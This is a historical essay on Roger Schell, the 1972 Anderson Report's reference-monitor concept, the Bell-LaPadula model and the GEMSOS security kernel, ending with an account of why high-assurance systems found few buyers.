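# Roger Schell, the Reference Monitor and the GEMSOS Security Kernel

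## The 1972 Anderson Report and the idea of a reference monitor

Roger Schell is a retired US Air Force colonel and a pioneer of high-assurance computer security. This approach assumes a determined adversary and bases confidence in a system on its structure and on proof. Schell grew up in Montana, trained as an electrical engineer and spent most of the 1960s managing software for American air defence. In 1972 he commissioned the study that became known as the Anderson Report. The report set out the idea of a reference monitor, an abstract mechanism that uses a policy to check every attempt by a program to access information. In the 1980s Schell was deputy director of the National Computer Security Center, where he helped lead work on the government's criteria for rating secure computers. He was later the architect of GEMSOS, a small operating-system core based on the reference monitor idea.

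He puts all enforcement of a security policy in one small component and uses a mathematical model to argue that this component is correct. Nobody then has to trust the rest of the system, however large or badly written it is. Some recent proposals for provably safe AI rely on a similar division between a small verified part and a large unverified one.

Schell gave the fullest account of how the idea arose in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D* (2012), which the historian Jeffrey Yost recorded forty years after the events.

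### The Pentagon's problem

Schell finished a doctorate at MIT in 1971 and went to the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts, where he expected to build a management information system. His superiors instead gave him a problem from the Pentagon. An Air Force computer centre at the Pentagon served both the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which handled Top Secret material, and the air staff, which handled only Secret material. The two groups shared files and wanted to do so on a single machine. Top Secret users were supposed to be able to read the Secret files without giving Secret users any way to reach the Top Secret ones. Schell told Yost that he had at first called the problem unsolvable.

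Multilevel security is the problem of handling data of several classifications on one system when some users are not cleared for all of it. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, contrasted it with what the military called dedicated mode, in which guards and fences surround the machine and everyone inside the perimeter may see everything on it. The computer does not have to enforce security in that mode, so no fault in it can reveal a secret to someone without clearance. In multilevel mode the computer has to keep some users away from some information, and any fault in its controls could allow a breach.

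The Air Force mostly avoided keeping classified data on a computer while it had users who weren't cleared to see all of it. It bought separate computers for different classification levels, ran the levels at different hours and purged the memory in between, or cleared every user to the highest level on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) estimated that such workarounds cost about $100 million a year.

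An earlier inquiry had not helped much. In 1967 the Defense Science Board convened a task force on computer security, and its findings became known as the Ware Report, after Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) states that the task force discovered that nobody understood the problem well, and so it recommended less research than it had planned. The first volume is harsher, suggesting that the Ware Report may have done harm by listing criteria that were necessary for security but not sufficient. Schell complained that the report described the problem as hard without explaining what to do about it.

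### Why testing and patching failed

The Pentagon's machine was a General Electric 635 running the GCOS operating system. James Anderson, an independent consultant who had sat on Ware's committee, already had the contract to assess it, and he took Schell along as a pupil. They used penetration testing, in which a "tiger team" logs in as an ordinary user and tries to defeat the controls. They found that GCOS checked a password by copying part of the password list into main memory, and that it left the copy where a user could print it without leaving a trace.

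Fixing the flaw and testing again did not make such systems secure. Schell recounts that an intelligence organisation tried this with much the same system, at considerable expense, but the tiger team got around the fixes and also reached classified information on other computers in the same network. Anderson gives figures for another large, unnamed system. After a successful attack, making and testing over 250 changes took its owner and manufacturer 10 to 15 man-years. The next attack succeeded in less than one man-week.

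Schell's explanation is partly that new attackers tend to find holes that earlier teams missed, and that the fixes come from the same fallible designers as the original flaws. An attacker also needs only one hole, so the defender must find them all. Anderson adds that when a tiger team fails to get in, the failure shows only that this team found nothing, and whether the system is secure remains unknown.

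All of this concerns accidental flaws. Schell worried more about subversion, the deliberate planting of hidden functions in a system during its design, manufacture, delivery or maintenance. The typical result is a trap door, a hidden function that gives access to whoever knows how to trigger it. If the trigger is a secret key, tests that do not supply the key will not reveal the trap door. Schell told Yost of a project at McDonnell Douglas in the late 1960s where testers, tired of being told that the "last bug" was gone, planted a trap door to show the sponsors that further testing would never find it. Schell was not there and knew the story as legend, but soon afterwards he planted a trap door himself, in a General Electric system that belonged to the intelligence community.

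The best-documented case came after the panel had reported. Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT that Honeywell sold, had the strongest security design of its day. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) look back on their attack on it, first published in 1974. In one flaw they exploited, Multics checked a user's request and then carried it out, but the user could alter the request between the two steps. Honeywell repaired the flaws they reported, and the team then broke into the new version through a hole the repairs had opened.

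Schell arranged a demonstration for a Honeywell vice president. Paul Karger, then a young Air Force officer, printed one visitor's password. The visitors' system administrator objected that the team must have found it in the rubbish, so Schell had him change his own password on the spot, and Karger printed the new one. Honeywell agreed to pay half the cost of adding multilevel controls.

The team also planted trap doors in Multics. In 1979 Schell wrote that one consisted of fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000, and that the manufacturer could not find it even when it knew the trap door existed and how it worked. A later account by Karger and Schell is more detailed and a little less absolute. It describes a trap door that they put into the development system at MIT and that Honeywell unknowingly shipped to the Pentagon. They had left it harmless, one instruction short of working. Their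 1974 report hinted at it, and about a year after publication an intensive security audit at General Motors found it because it returned an odd error. The exercise proved that a vendor could miss a planted function in quality assurance and distribute it to customers, but not that an audit could never find one.

Reading the source code does not always reveal a trap door either. The 1974 report pointed out that a trap door in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, could insert further trap doors into the operating system and reproduce itself whenever someone recompiled the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a trap door.

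In 1972 Anderson conceded that there was no evidence of malicious trap doors in the system software of the time, but said there was no technical barrier to planting them. The case for worrying about subversion therefore rested on what a hostile intelligence service could do and would want to do, which Schell thought was enough. His favourite comparison was with the German command in the Second World War, which assumed Enigma was safe because it had no proof that anyone had broken it.

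### "This and only this"

Schell had met a more basic difficulty before he knew any theory. In the 1960s the SAGE air defence system controlled BOMARC, a nuclear-armed anti-bomber missile, and the Air Force asked him to sign a study that found the launch arrangements safe because people had to turn keys. He refused. The keys only fed a computer, which sent the launch command. Safety therefore depended on a program, and he told Yost that no number of people inspecting a program can establish that it does "this and only this".

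At MIT he learned a reason from computability theory, which shows, in his words, that no "effective procedure" takes a set of code and produces a specification for it. He doesn't name a theorem, but the closest standard result is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It covers every property of what a program computes, rather than of its text, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

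The core of the proof can be put in terms of trap doors. For any program P and input x, one can write a new program that runs P on x, throws away the result, and then opens a trap door. The new program misbehaves exactly when P finishes on x. A perfect detector of such misbehaviour would therefore reveal, for every P and x, whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

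The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a real computer has a finite number of states, and in principle someone could check them all. Schell replies that the number is close enough to infinity for practical purposes. In 1979 he wrote that the sun would burn out before anyone finished testing all possible programs on a substantial computer. His reply is fair, but it is a claim about how long testing would take rather than a theorem.

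The other gap matters more for Schell's project. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but programmers can still write a particular program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and they can refuse to run code that lacks such a proof. Schell had seen something like this at MIT, where the visiting Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra taught that programmers should build software in layers simple enough to reason about. Schell was sceptical, and Dijkstra told him to try it. He rewrote the program that starts up Multics, about a thousand lines, in Dijkstra's style. It ran correctly the first time, which had never happened to him with a program of that length. This is only an anecdote, but the experience changed how he thought about software. If inspecting finished code is hopeless in general, programmers have to keep the critical code small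 and write it for verification from the beginning.

### The panel

Schell's office set up a panel to start where the Ware Report had stopped, with Schell as project officer. Ted Glaser, a computer architect at Case Western Reserve University who had worked on Multics, chaired it. Anderson wrote the report because Glaser was blind, which made note-taking awkward, and because Anderson had a company that could hold the contract. The other eight members came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the research corporation MITRE, the contractors TRW and System Development Corporation, and Case Western, with one private consultant.

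The panel discussed several approaches. One was software that would read a document and recognise whether its content was classified, so the system would not have to track labels. Schell calls this the AI alternative and connects it with Daniel Edwards of the NSA, who had been in the AI group at MIT as a student. The idea was mostly dropped, but the Anderson Report lists automatic classification among the topics for longer-term research.

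Eldred Nelson of TRW brought another approach from his work on missile-targeting programs, where engineers tested the paths that execution could take through the code. The number of paths quickly becomes too large to test. A program with forty independent yes-or-no branches in a row has 2⁴⁰ paths, about a trillion, and GCOS had at least 200,000 instructions. Schell's own objection was that path testing might produce fairly reliable software but included no statement of the security policy, so even a thorough test would not check whether Secret users could reach Top Secret files.

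His own proposal was to have one small central part of the operating system contain and enforce the policy, so that security would not depend on how the rest behaved. He wrote this up in a fraction of a page for a workshop at Princeton. The organiser admitted him only after Anderson threatened to stay away. By his account, the proposal was poorly received. Some participants thought it was like asking for perpetual motion, and others said he had merely described an operating system.

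The panel was not convinced either. Schell told Yost that the idea went into the report "by default", because he and Anderson had written something down and nobody had a better alternative. In the report, however, Anderson says the panel believed these principles were the most promising approach, and all the members signed a letter agreeing with the substance of the programme. Schell had insisted on the signatures, and people sign reports for many reasons, so both accounts can be true. The letter at least shows that the members were willing to recommend spending money on the idea.

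### What a reference monitor is

The report starts with controlled sharing. A subject is an active entity, such as a user or a running program, and an object is anything a subject might use, such as a file, a region of memory or a device. A matrix A has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and the entry A[s, o] is the set of operations that subject s may perform on object o. A request by s to perform operation m on o should succeed only if m is in A[s, o].

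The reference monitor is the idea that something checks every reference a program makes to any program, data or device. Anderson calls the hardware and software that do the checking a "reference validation mechanism", and uses "security kernel" for the part of a real system that contains it. One footnote restricts the kernel to software, but in later usage, including Schell's in 1979, a security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor.

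The mechanism has to meet three requirements.

- **It must be tamper-proof.** If a program can alter the mechanism, the program can switch off the check or change the answer.
- **It must always be invoked.** Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus itself, and someone then has to verify that program to the same standard.
- **It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.** Otherwise nobody can know whether it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system, even if it happens to be flawless.

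The Anderson Report applies the three requirements for a reference monitor to the GE 635. The machine's hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a rudimentary reference monitor. But a program that wanted to read or print anything had to call GCOS, and most of GCOS ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Tiger teams had already shown that the system could be tampered with.

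The report states the concept's limits. It depends on the system correctly identifying its users, guards protecting the building, cryptography protecting the communication lines, and the hardware working. The danger of subversion also moves to the kernel, where someone could still plant a trap door. The panel wanted cleared staff to write the kernel in a secure environment, using compilers that were certified or whose output could be independently checked. These requirements are demanding, but much less so for a kernel than for an entire operating system. The report's cost table lists $8,000 as the price of breaking into a repaired system and "blocked" for a redesigned one, though the second entry was a forecast because nobody had built such a system in 1972.

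### Who thought of it

Schell says that the idea of the reference monitor was his, and that he drew on a paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson and on Multics. Lampson's paper gave him the access matrix, with something between subjects and objects to control access. Schell added that this intermediary should know and enforce a particular policy. Multics convinced him that it could be built, and he told Yost that without Multics the problem would have stayed hopeless. Most computers kept information in files, tapes and disks, each with its own software, and he could not see where a small checker would fit. Multics kept all information in segments, blocks of memory to which the hardware controlled access. Segments could be the objects and processes the subjects, and a small kernel close to the hardware could control all of them.

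Documents from the time support parts of this. Anderson names Multics and similar machines as the best basis for a secure system, but he takes his matrix from a 1972 paper by Scott Graham and Peter Denning rather than from Lampson. The difference is small because Graham and Denning had built on Lampson's model. The report credits no individual with the reference monitor and thanks Schell for his "contributions and encouragement". The 1974 Multics report that Karger and Schell reprint, which Schell co-wrote, says that the panel introduced the concept. This evidence is consistent with Schell's claim to have proposed the idea but does not independently confirm it.

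Schell's memory for dates is loose. He recalled that the panel "dragged on for a couple years, probably", but according to the report's foreword, the study ran from 2 February to 1 September 1972, with six meetings of the full panel. He had received his doctorate in 1971, and the printed volumes are dated October 1972. Perhaps he was including his earlier work with Anderson on the Pentagon's machine, or the years of follow-up, but his account of who said what at those meetings still deserves some caution.

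Schell credits the panel, and Glaser in particular, with demanding a precise mathematical model of what the reference monitor was supposed to do, to test whether the idea was coherent. This detail does match the report's development programme, whose first task is to produce such a model. Schell assigned the work to a team at Case Western and another at MITRE, and the MITRE team's model became known as the Bell-LaPadula model.

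## How GEMSOS enforces its policy and what was proved about it

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed their model over several years, starting in 1972. It turns the military's rules about clearances into a comparison of two labels, which a small kernel can make whenever a program requests data.

### The Bell-LaPadula rules

Each subject and object has a label (ℓ, C), where ℓ is a level such as Secret or Top Secret and C is a set of categories such as {Nuclear} or {NATO}. Each category restricts a subject area to people cleared for it. A label (ℓ₁, C₁) *dominates* (ℓ₂, C₂) if ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂, meaning that its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. For some pairs of labels, neither dominates the other.

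If L(x) is the label of x, the model's two main rules are:

- A subject s may read an object o only if L(s) dominates L(o). This is the simple security condition.
- A subject s may write to an object o only if L(o) dominates L(s). This is the *-property, pronounced "star property".

A subject therefore needs exactly the same label as an object to both read it and write to it. Suppose Alice's program runs at (Top Secret, {Nuclear}) and Bob's at (Secret, ∅), with no categories. The rules give them the following access to three segments:

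| | War plan (Top Secret, {Nuclear}) | Supply list (Secret, ∅) | Alliance file (Secret, {NATO}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's program | read and write | read | none |
| Bob's program | write | read and write | write |

Bob's program may write to two segments that it cannot read. This reveals nothing to Bob, but he could damage them. GEMSOS guards against such damage with a second set of labels for integrity. According to *Implementation of a Parallel Multilevel Secure Process* (Pratt, 1988), a master's thesis that describes the system, a program may modify an object only if the program's integrity label dominates the object's, and may observe it only if the object's integrity label dominates the program's.

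The write rule is meant to stop Trojan horses, which are programs with a useful purpose and a hidden harmful one. Suppose Bob writes a text editor that secretly copies whatever it opens into the supply list, and Alice runs it. The editor runs with Alice's label, so it can read the war plan. Passwords don't help because, as Pratt points out, the person running the program is an authorised user. But the copy requires write access to the supply list, whose label does not dominate the editor's, so the kernel refuses it without having to detect that the editor is malicious.

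Real systems need exceptions to the policy. Declassifying a file, for example, means writing its contents to a lower level. GEMSOS therefore allows multilevel subjects, which can read and write across a range of levels. A Trojan horse in one of these could leak information from the top of its range to the bottom, so someone has to verify such a program much as they would the kernel.

### The basic security theorem and System Z

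Bell and LaPadula treated a computer as a sequence of states, each recording who currently has what access to what. A state is secure if every access in it obeys the rules. Their basic security theorem says that if the first state is secure, and every operation that starts in a secure state ends in one, then the system never reaches an insecure state. The proof is by induction on the number of operations.

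John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory objected that the theorem proves very little about security. In 1985 he replaced the write rule with one that lets subjects write downwards, and showed that a theorem of the same form still held. He later described an absurd machine called System Z, which responds to any access request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level and granting the request. All the labels are then equal, so every state obeys both rules and the system is secure according to the theorem, even though anyone can read anything.

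Bell replied in 1988 that such a model expresses a chosen set of requirements and does not define security. Anyone who objects to System Z can add a requirement restricting label changes, usually called tranquillity, which System Z will fail. Both men have a point, because the theorem is a valid way to organise a proof but does not show that the requirements are the right ones.

Irvine's *A Multilevel File System for High Assurance* (1995) describes the label on each GEMSOS segment as immutable, so no request can lower it.

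### GEMSOS from the hardware up

Gemini Computers, a small company in California, built GEMSOS (Gemini Multiprocessing Secure Operating System) for machines with up to eight Intel processors. Schell had worked on similar designs at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. He supervised O'Connell and Richardson's *Distributed, Secure Design for a Multi-Microprocessor Operating System* (1979) and co-wrote *Secure Archival Storage System, Part II* (Schell, Cox and Perdue, 1981), which describes a kernel for another microprocessor. In that design, as in GEMSOS, the kernel enforces the mandatory policy and a layer above it handles discretionary policy, meaning the permissions that users set for one another.

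GEMSOS relies on two features of Intel's 80286 processor and its successors, segmentation and protection rings. With segmentation, a program refers to memory by naming a segment and a position in it, and the processor looks up a descriptor that gives the segment's location, length and permitted kinds of access. The processor stops the program if it goes past the end of the segment or tries to write to a read-only one. The protection rings are four privilege levels that prevent less privileged code from accessing more privileged code and data. The kernel runs in ring 0, the discretionary controls in ring 1, and everything else in rings 2 and 3.

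The NSA's evaluators wrote that the software "takes full advantage" of these features. Aesec, which now sells GEMSOS and which Schell has led, quotes them in its technical note *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017). Aesec also says that Schell consulted with Intel on the features when Intel was designing the 80286.

The kernel's code is organized in layers, each of which depends only on the ones below it. Aesec's product overview, *GEMSOS Security Kernel RTOS*, gives the number of layers as 14. Because no dependencies are circular, a reviewer can verify the bottom layer first, rely on it when checking the next one, and continue upwards. Schell had learned this style of construction from Dijkstra at MIT.

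As in Multics, segments hold all the stored information. The kernel has no notion of a file, and most of the work of running devices takes place outside it. If Alice's program wants to read the supply list, the request goes roughly as follows:

1. The program calls the kernel through a controlled entry point, giving the segment's position in a tree of segments and asking for read access.
2. The kernel compares the two labels. Alice's label dominates the supply list's, so the kernel agrees. It would have refused a request to write.
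3. The kernel enters the segment in the process's Known Segment Table and returns a local number for it. GEMSOS calls this "making known" a segment.
4. A further call brings the segment into memory, with a descriptor that permits reading only. From then on, the processor checks each instruction that touches the segment.

GEMSOS compares the labels once, and the hardware then checks every reference, so the kernel does not have to be called each time a program reads a byte. This is sound only because the segment's label cannot change after the comparison.

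Irvine analysed GARNETS, a general-purpose file system that Gemini designed to run on GEMSOS's bare interface as an untrusted program. Even if GARNETS contained a Trojan horse, the kernel would prevent it from moving Top Secret data into a Secret file. But GARNETS could scramble its own directories and make files hard to find, because the kernel's guarantee covers who can read and change data, not whether the file system works. GARNETS also needed trusted subjects for a few jobs, such as deleting a directory whose label is higher than its parent's.

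### Locks and eventcounts

The rules control reading and writing, but programs can also communicate through covert channels, which are mechanisms that nobody intended for communication. Schell's example is the lock, a standard tool for preventing one program from changing data while another is reading it.

Suppose Alice's program locks the supply list while copying it, and Bob's program can detect that it has to wait before making a change. A Trojan horse in Alice's program can then take the lock to send a 1 and leave it free to send a 0. The state of the lock carries information from a Top Secret program to a Secret one, even though the Trojan horse never writes to a Secret segment.

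If the two programs can exchange 100 such signals a second, the channel carries up to 100 bits a second. At that rate, a 56-bit key for DES, the encryption standard that Gemini's machines used, would leak in just over half a second. A document of 20,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take about 27 minutes. If other activity randomly flips one signal in ten, the channel's theoretical capacity falls to about 53 bits a second, which is still enough to leak the key in about a second.

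GEMSOS synchronizes processes with eventcounts, which David Reed and Rajendra Kanodia described in 1979. An eventcount is a counter that can only increase. A program can *advance* it by one, *read* its value, or *await* a given value. Advancing returns no information, so it is purely a write. Reading and awaiting change nothing that another program can see, so they are purely reads. GEMSOS can therefore apply the Bell-LaPadula rules to each operation separately. It could not do this with a lock, because taking a lock involves both reading and writing.

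The system can protect the supply list with two eventcounts labelled Secret. S counts writes started and F counts writes finished, and both begin with the same value. Bob's program advances S, changes the data and then advances F. Alice's program records the value of F, copies the data and then reads S. If S equals the recorded value of F, no change overlapped with the copy. Otherwise the copy may be inconsistent, and the program tries again. Nothing Alice's program does affects what Bob sees in the counters, so the leak of 100 bits a second through the lock falls to zero.

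The disadvantage is that a busy writer can force the reader to keep retrying. Bob can delay Alice, but he learns nothing from the delay. Multiple writers also need to take turns, so they use a sequencer, which gives out numbered tickets. Taking a ticket both reads and changes the sequencer, so GEMSOS allows only subjects with the same label as the sequencer to take one.

According to Pratt, every GEMSOS segment includes an eventcount and a sequencer that share its name and label, so the kernel has no extra objects to track. GARNETS follows the same principle and has no read locks. It updates a file's last-read time only if the reader is at the file's level. Otherwise a Top Secret program could send signals just by opening Secret files.

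Eventcounts close one covert channel, but programs still share processors, memory and disks, and one program may be able to measure how long another makes it wait. Such timing channels are harder to find than storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can observe. Pratt reports that there were no formal techniques for finding timing channels. Aesec advertises configurations free of storage channels, but that claim does not cover timing channels.

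### What Class A1 required

Customers cannot easily tell whether a vendor has done all this properly, so the US government published the Orange Book, the rating criteria that Schell helped to develop. The first edition appeared on 15 August 1983, according to a guide to covert channels in the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*.

The Orange Book's four divisions correspond roughly to increasingly capable attackers. Division D is for systems that don't qualify for a higher division. Division C relies on permissions that users set themselves and on holding individuals accountable, which does little against a Trojan horse. Division B adds labels and mandatory rules, and its top class, B3, requires a complete reference monitor and strong resistance to penetration. Division A's only class, A1, requires the same security functions as B3, plus evidence that the design is right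 and that nobody has tampered with the product. Schell wrote in 2016 that only A1 systems "substantially deal with the problems of subversion".

The evidence forms a chain from the written policy to the machine on the customer's premises:

| Link | What Class A1 required | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to model | A mathematical model, proved consistent with its axioms and sufficient to enforce the policy | Formal within the model, but whether it captures the written regulations is a judgement |
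| Model to formal top-level specification | A demonstration that the specified kernel interface is consistent with the model | A combination of formal and informal techniques |
| Specification to source code | A mapping between the two, which could be manual, and tests of the implementation | Informal |
| Source code to object code | Controlled tools for building each version and comparing it with the last, and expert analysis of both kinds of code | Informal |
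| Object code to delivered product | Protected master copies, secure distribution and checks that the customer received the right version | Procedural |

Machine-assisted proof was most useful in the second link. The specification describes what each kernel call does to the system's state, and the developer shows that no call can turn a secure state into an insecure one. The basic security theorem then extends this result to every sequence of calls. In *Unix (In)Security*, a post to a Unix discussion group, jbn (1985) described how this worked for KSOS, a secure Unix kernel developed at Ford Aerospace. A program combined the specification with the Bell-LaPadula model and generated theorems for an automatic prover. In jbn's view, this was "interesting but not too useful in practice".

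The third link is weaker. A specification might correctly require the kernel to grant read access only if the subject's label dominates the object's, while a programmer gets the comparison backwards for one unusual combination of categories. The proof about the specification would remain valid, and only reading the code or running a well-chosen test would reveal the mistake. A system could still meet Class A1 if evaluators found a few correctable flaws in its implementation, but not if they found any in its design.

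Class A1 required verification of the design but not a machine-checked proof of the code. The Orange Book left source-level proof to a possible future class. Even much later, evaluation schemes did not demand such proofs and many people thought them infeasible, according to *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement*, a paper about a kernel whose developers did prove its code correct.

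The same future class was to require that only cleared staff design the kernel, in a trusted facility, and was also to cover the correctness of compilers. Class A1 therefore required less protection against subversion during development than the Anderson panel had wanted in 1972. Comparing each version with the last would help expose an unauthorised change, but a trap door inserted by the compiler could be present in both versions.

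### The Gemini processor's rating

GEMSOS took about a decade to reach A1, the top class. Cavalcanti (1986), in *Modelling of a Multilevel Secure Tactical Combat Computer System*, reported that the government was evaluating it for B3, with A1 as the ultimate goal. Two years later, Pratt still described A1 as a possibility. In May 1995, Irvine called the Gemini Trusted Network Processor, the product built around the kernel, "recently evaluated" at A1. The government's final evaluation report, on version 1.01, is dated 28 June 1995.

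The rating was for a network component that enforces mandatory policy. Discretionary controls could run on top of it, but the mandatory guarantee did not depend on them. The rules for rating such components came from the *Trusted Network Interpretation*, which applied the Orange Book to networks in 1987. Schell, by then at Gemini, sat on its working group, and two of his colleagues also contributed. He had helped shape both standards used to rate his own product, although the government did the evaluation.

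Aesec's marketing sometimes goes further than the evaluation. Aesec's *Collected Resources* quotes the final report as saying that the methods of division A assure that a system's controls can effectively protect sensitive information "[against subversion]". Aesec added the bracketed words, which are a reasonable reading of Class A1's purpose because controlled development and secure distribution make subversion harder. On the same page, Aesec says that the government certified a "prior version" of GEMSOS and that the company has since updated the kernel for modern hardware, but the 1995 report doesn't cover those updates.

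Aesec also calls it "negligent" of seL4's developers to claim the first comprehensive verification of a general-purpose kernel, because the formal analysis of GEMSOS came earlier. GEMSOS did have a formally verified design before seL4, but the seL4 claim rests on a proof that extends to the code, and Class A1 never required such a proof.

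## What security kernels achieved and why few were bought

GEMSOS was one of very few products to reach Class A1. The US government completed 76 evaluations under the Orange Book between 1984 and 1998, according to figures in Lipner (2015), *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Only four were at A1, while 60 were at C2, which suited existing commercial systems, or B1, which suited those systems with labels added. Steven Lipner supervised MITRE's work on the Bell-LaPadula model and later managed a kernel project at Digital Equipment Corporation.

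Some kernels never went through an evaluation, so Schell's judgement that they would have passed has to be kept apart from the official ratings:

| System | Purpose | Class A1 status |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-11/45 kernel | Demonstration | No rating, but A1 in Schell's judgement |
| SCOMP | Communications processor | Rated A1 in 1984 |
| SACDIN | Messages to missile sites | No rating, but A1 in Schell's judgement |
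| GEMSOS | Network controller in BLACKER, among other uses | Rated A1 in 1995 as a network component |
| VAX kernel | Running standard operating systems at several levels | Under evaluation when Digital cancelled it in 1990 |

### The systems

Lee Schiller of MITRE built the first running security kernel in the 1970s, on a Digital PDP-11/45 minicomputer. Schell chose that model because its hardware had segmentation and three protection rings. He told Yost that the kernel met all three requirements for a reference monitor, though he conceded that its functions were limited. Schiller's work showed that a small team could build a kernel on a commercial machine. No one yet knew whether such a kernel could support a useful general-purpose system.

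SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, started as an accessory for Multics. Schell paid Honeywell to build it, using Pentagon money meant for paper and printer ribbons. It was based on a Honeywell minicomputer that had neither segmentation nor rings, so the engineers added both with a plug-in unit. Schell wanted to show manufacturers that they could support a kernel without redesigning their machines. The kernel for Multics was never funded, and SCOMP became a product in its own right. An updated version was still on sale in 2014, and Lipner calls it the only survivor of the high-assurance systems.

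SACDIN was a network for controlling the Strategic Air Command's Minuteman missiles. The Air Force wanted to send new targets electronically and mainly feared that someone would alter a target, rather than read it. The specification therefore included integrity rules that Kenneth Biba had adapted from the Bell-LaPadula model. It also required a security kernel, and manufacturers protested that nobody could deliver one. The Air Force withdrew the request and told Schell's office to remove every mention of a security kernel. His office replaced the phrase with another name, kept the definitions and reissued the document. IBM, which had protested the loudest, won the contract and hired Biba.

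Schell says SACDIN was still running in a missile silo around 2002. A 1982 draft of the Orange Book listed SACDIN's processors as an example of A1, but this is not independent support because Schell was deputy director of the centre that wrote the draft.

BLACKER was an NSA programme for encrypting traffic of several classifications on one network. Schell had heard, but wasn't sure, that the contractor, Unisys, had one controller that was fast enough and another that was secure enough, but none that was both. GEMSOS was already under evaluation, so Unisys approached Gemini with a specification that covered speed in far more detail than security. According to Schell, GEMSOS met the specification, and BLACKER became Gemini's first large contract. This suggests that a high-assurance kernel could do demanding work, but the account comes almost entirely from Schell, who had a stake in the product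 and gives no measurements.

Digital's kernel for its VAX computers came closest to what an ordinary customer might want. It was a virtual machine monitor (VMM), a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine had a label and ran one of Digital's standard operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX-32. A user who broke into the operating system of one virtual machine could endanger the others only through disks they shared.

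Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (1990) that Digital first considered a conventional kernel with an imitation of VMS on top. The imitation would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and engineers would have had to copy every later change to VMS. Virtual machines avoided this, but VMS used all four of the VAX's protection rings, and the kernel needed the most privileged one for itself. The designers therefore changed the processor's microcode so that the two innermost rings of each virtual machine shared one real ring.

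On a typical day before Digital cancelled the kernel, about 40 engineers and managers worked on it using familiar software in virtual machines running on the kernel itself. Karger and colleagues describe the response time as adequate.

Other projects went worse. In 1976 the Defense Department chose a design with a formally verified kernel for a data network called Autodin II. The project led to a court fight over what "formal specification" meant, fell two and a half years behind schedule, and was cancelled in 1982. Researchers at UCLA verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel for Unix and never finished. The successes show that skilled teams could build these systems, but not that a typical contractor could build one on time.

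### Cost and speed

Schell puts the cost of the Air Force programme from 1971 to 1976 at roughly $9 million, including SCOMP. The figure is uncertain because he gave it from memory 36 years later, and he says that government auditors at the time could not trace all of his funding. They reported that the programme had spent more, and achieved more, than the government had paid for. The $9 million covered research and early development, but not the kernel for Multics or years of evaluating and supporting a product.

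The programme ended in 1976 when the Pentagon's research office refused to fund that kernel. Schell recalls the office's verdict as "even if successful, would not be useful". The Air Force did not want to pay to solve a problem that all the services shared.

Honeywell's engineers predicted that adding multilevel controls to Multics would make every job take four times as long. Schell says the finished version ran slightly faster than the standard one because the engineers had cleaned up other code while adding the controls. Honeywell then shipped the same code to every customer and sold the controls as an option, enabled by a software switch.

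If Schell's memory is right, this is good evidence that checking labels slows a system down very little, but it is weak evidence about the performance of kernels. Karger and colleagues note that Multics with these controls was not a security kernel and received only a B2 rating. Restructuring an operating system around a small verified core might have slowed it down in ways that adding labels did not. The only evidence about kernels themselves is Schell's account of BLACKER and the VAX team's description of their kernel's performance as "adequate".

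### Why the market stayed small

Schell mostly blames people who gained from insecure systems. He told Yost that a vice-president at an aerospace company silenced a researcher interested in a secure multilevel product, because the product would have ended profitable service contracts. He also says that academics fought against making the Orange Book a national standard, since doing so implied that the main problems no longer needed research. The Black Forest Group, a consortium of large companies, wanted high-assurance machines to issue certificates for electronic commerce, but it gave up after another vendor bought the supplier of its prototype and declared the contracts void.

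Most of these stories are second-hand and involve unnamed companies, and some are also about weak demand. At another aerospace company, managers turned Schell down because their customer was not insisting on Class A1 and they could make more money without it. Schell says manufacturers had cooperated on the Orange Book because they expected the government to require high ratings when it bought computers, and that they were wrong. Even Gemini aimed for B3 at first, partly because it could not see a market for A1.

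SACDIN shows most clearly that a firm requirement could overcome a vendor's reluctance, though the government issued few such requirements. IBM had no interest in kernels and protested against having to build one, but did so when a large contract depended on it.

Lipner also attributes the shortage of products at B2 and above largely to limited demand. A 1987 government policy known as "C2 by '92" required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, which gave vendors a reason to seek the lower rating. The Orange Book was written in the expectation that commercial customers would want mandatory controls too, but by 1990 it was clear that they did not. General Motors used the controls in Multics, and Schell understood that Ford did too, but such exceptions were too few to sustain a market.

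In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Schell also accused the NSA of discouraging agencies from buying existing products by promising its own. His main example is MISSI, a multilevel security programme. He told Yost that Gemini had 30 good prospects for GEMSOS and that all of them decided to wait for MISSI, which never delivered what they were waiting for. The head of Boeing's A1 project reportedly believed that MISSI had put every A1 vendor out of business. Both men were disappointed sellers, but their accounts agree, and it is plausible that buyers would wait for a product the NSA had promised. MISSI cannot explain the whole decline, because it dates from the 1990s and Digital left the market in 1990.

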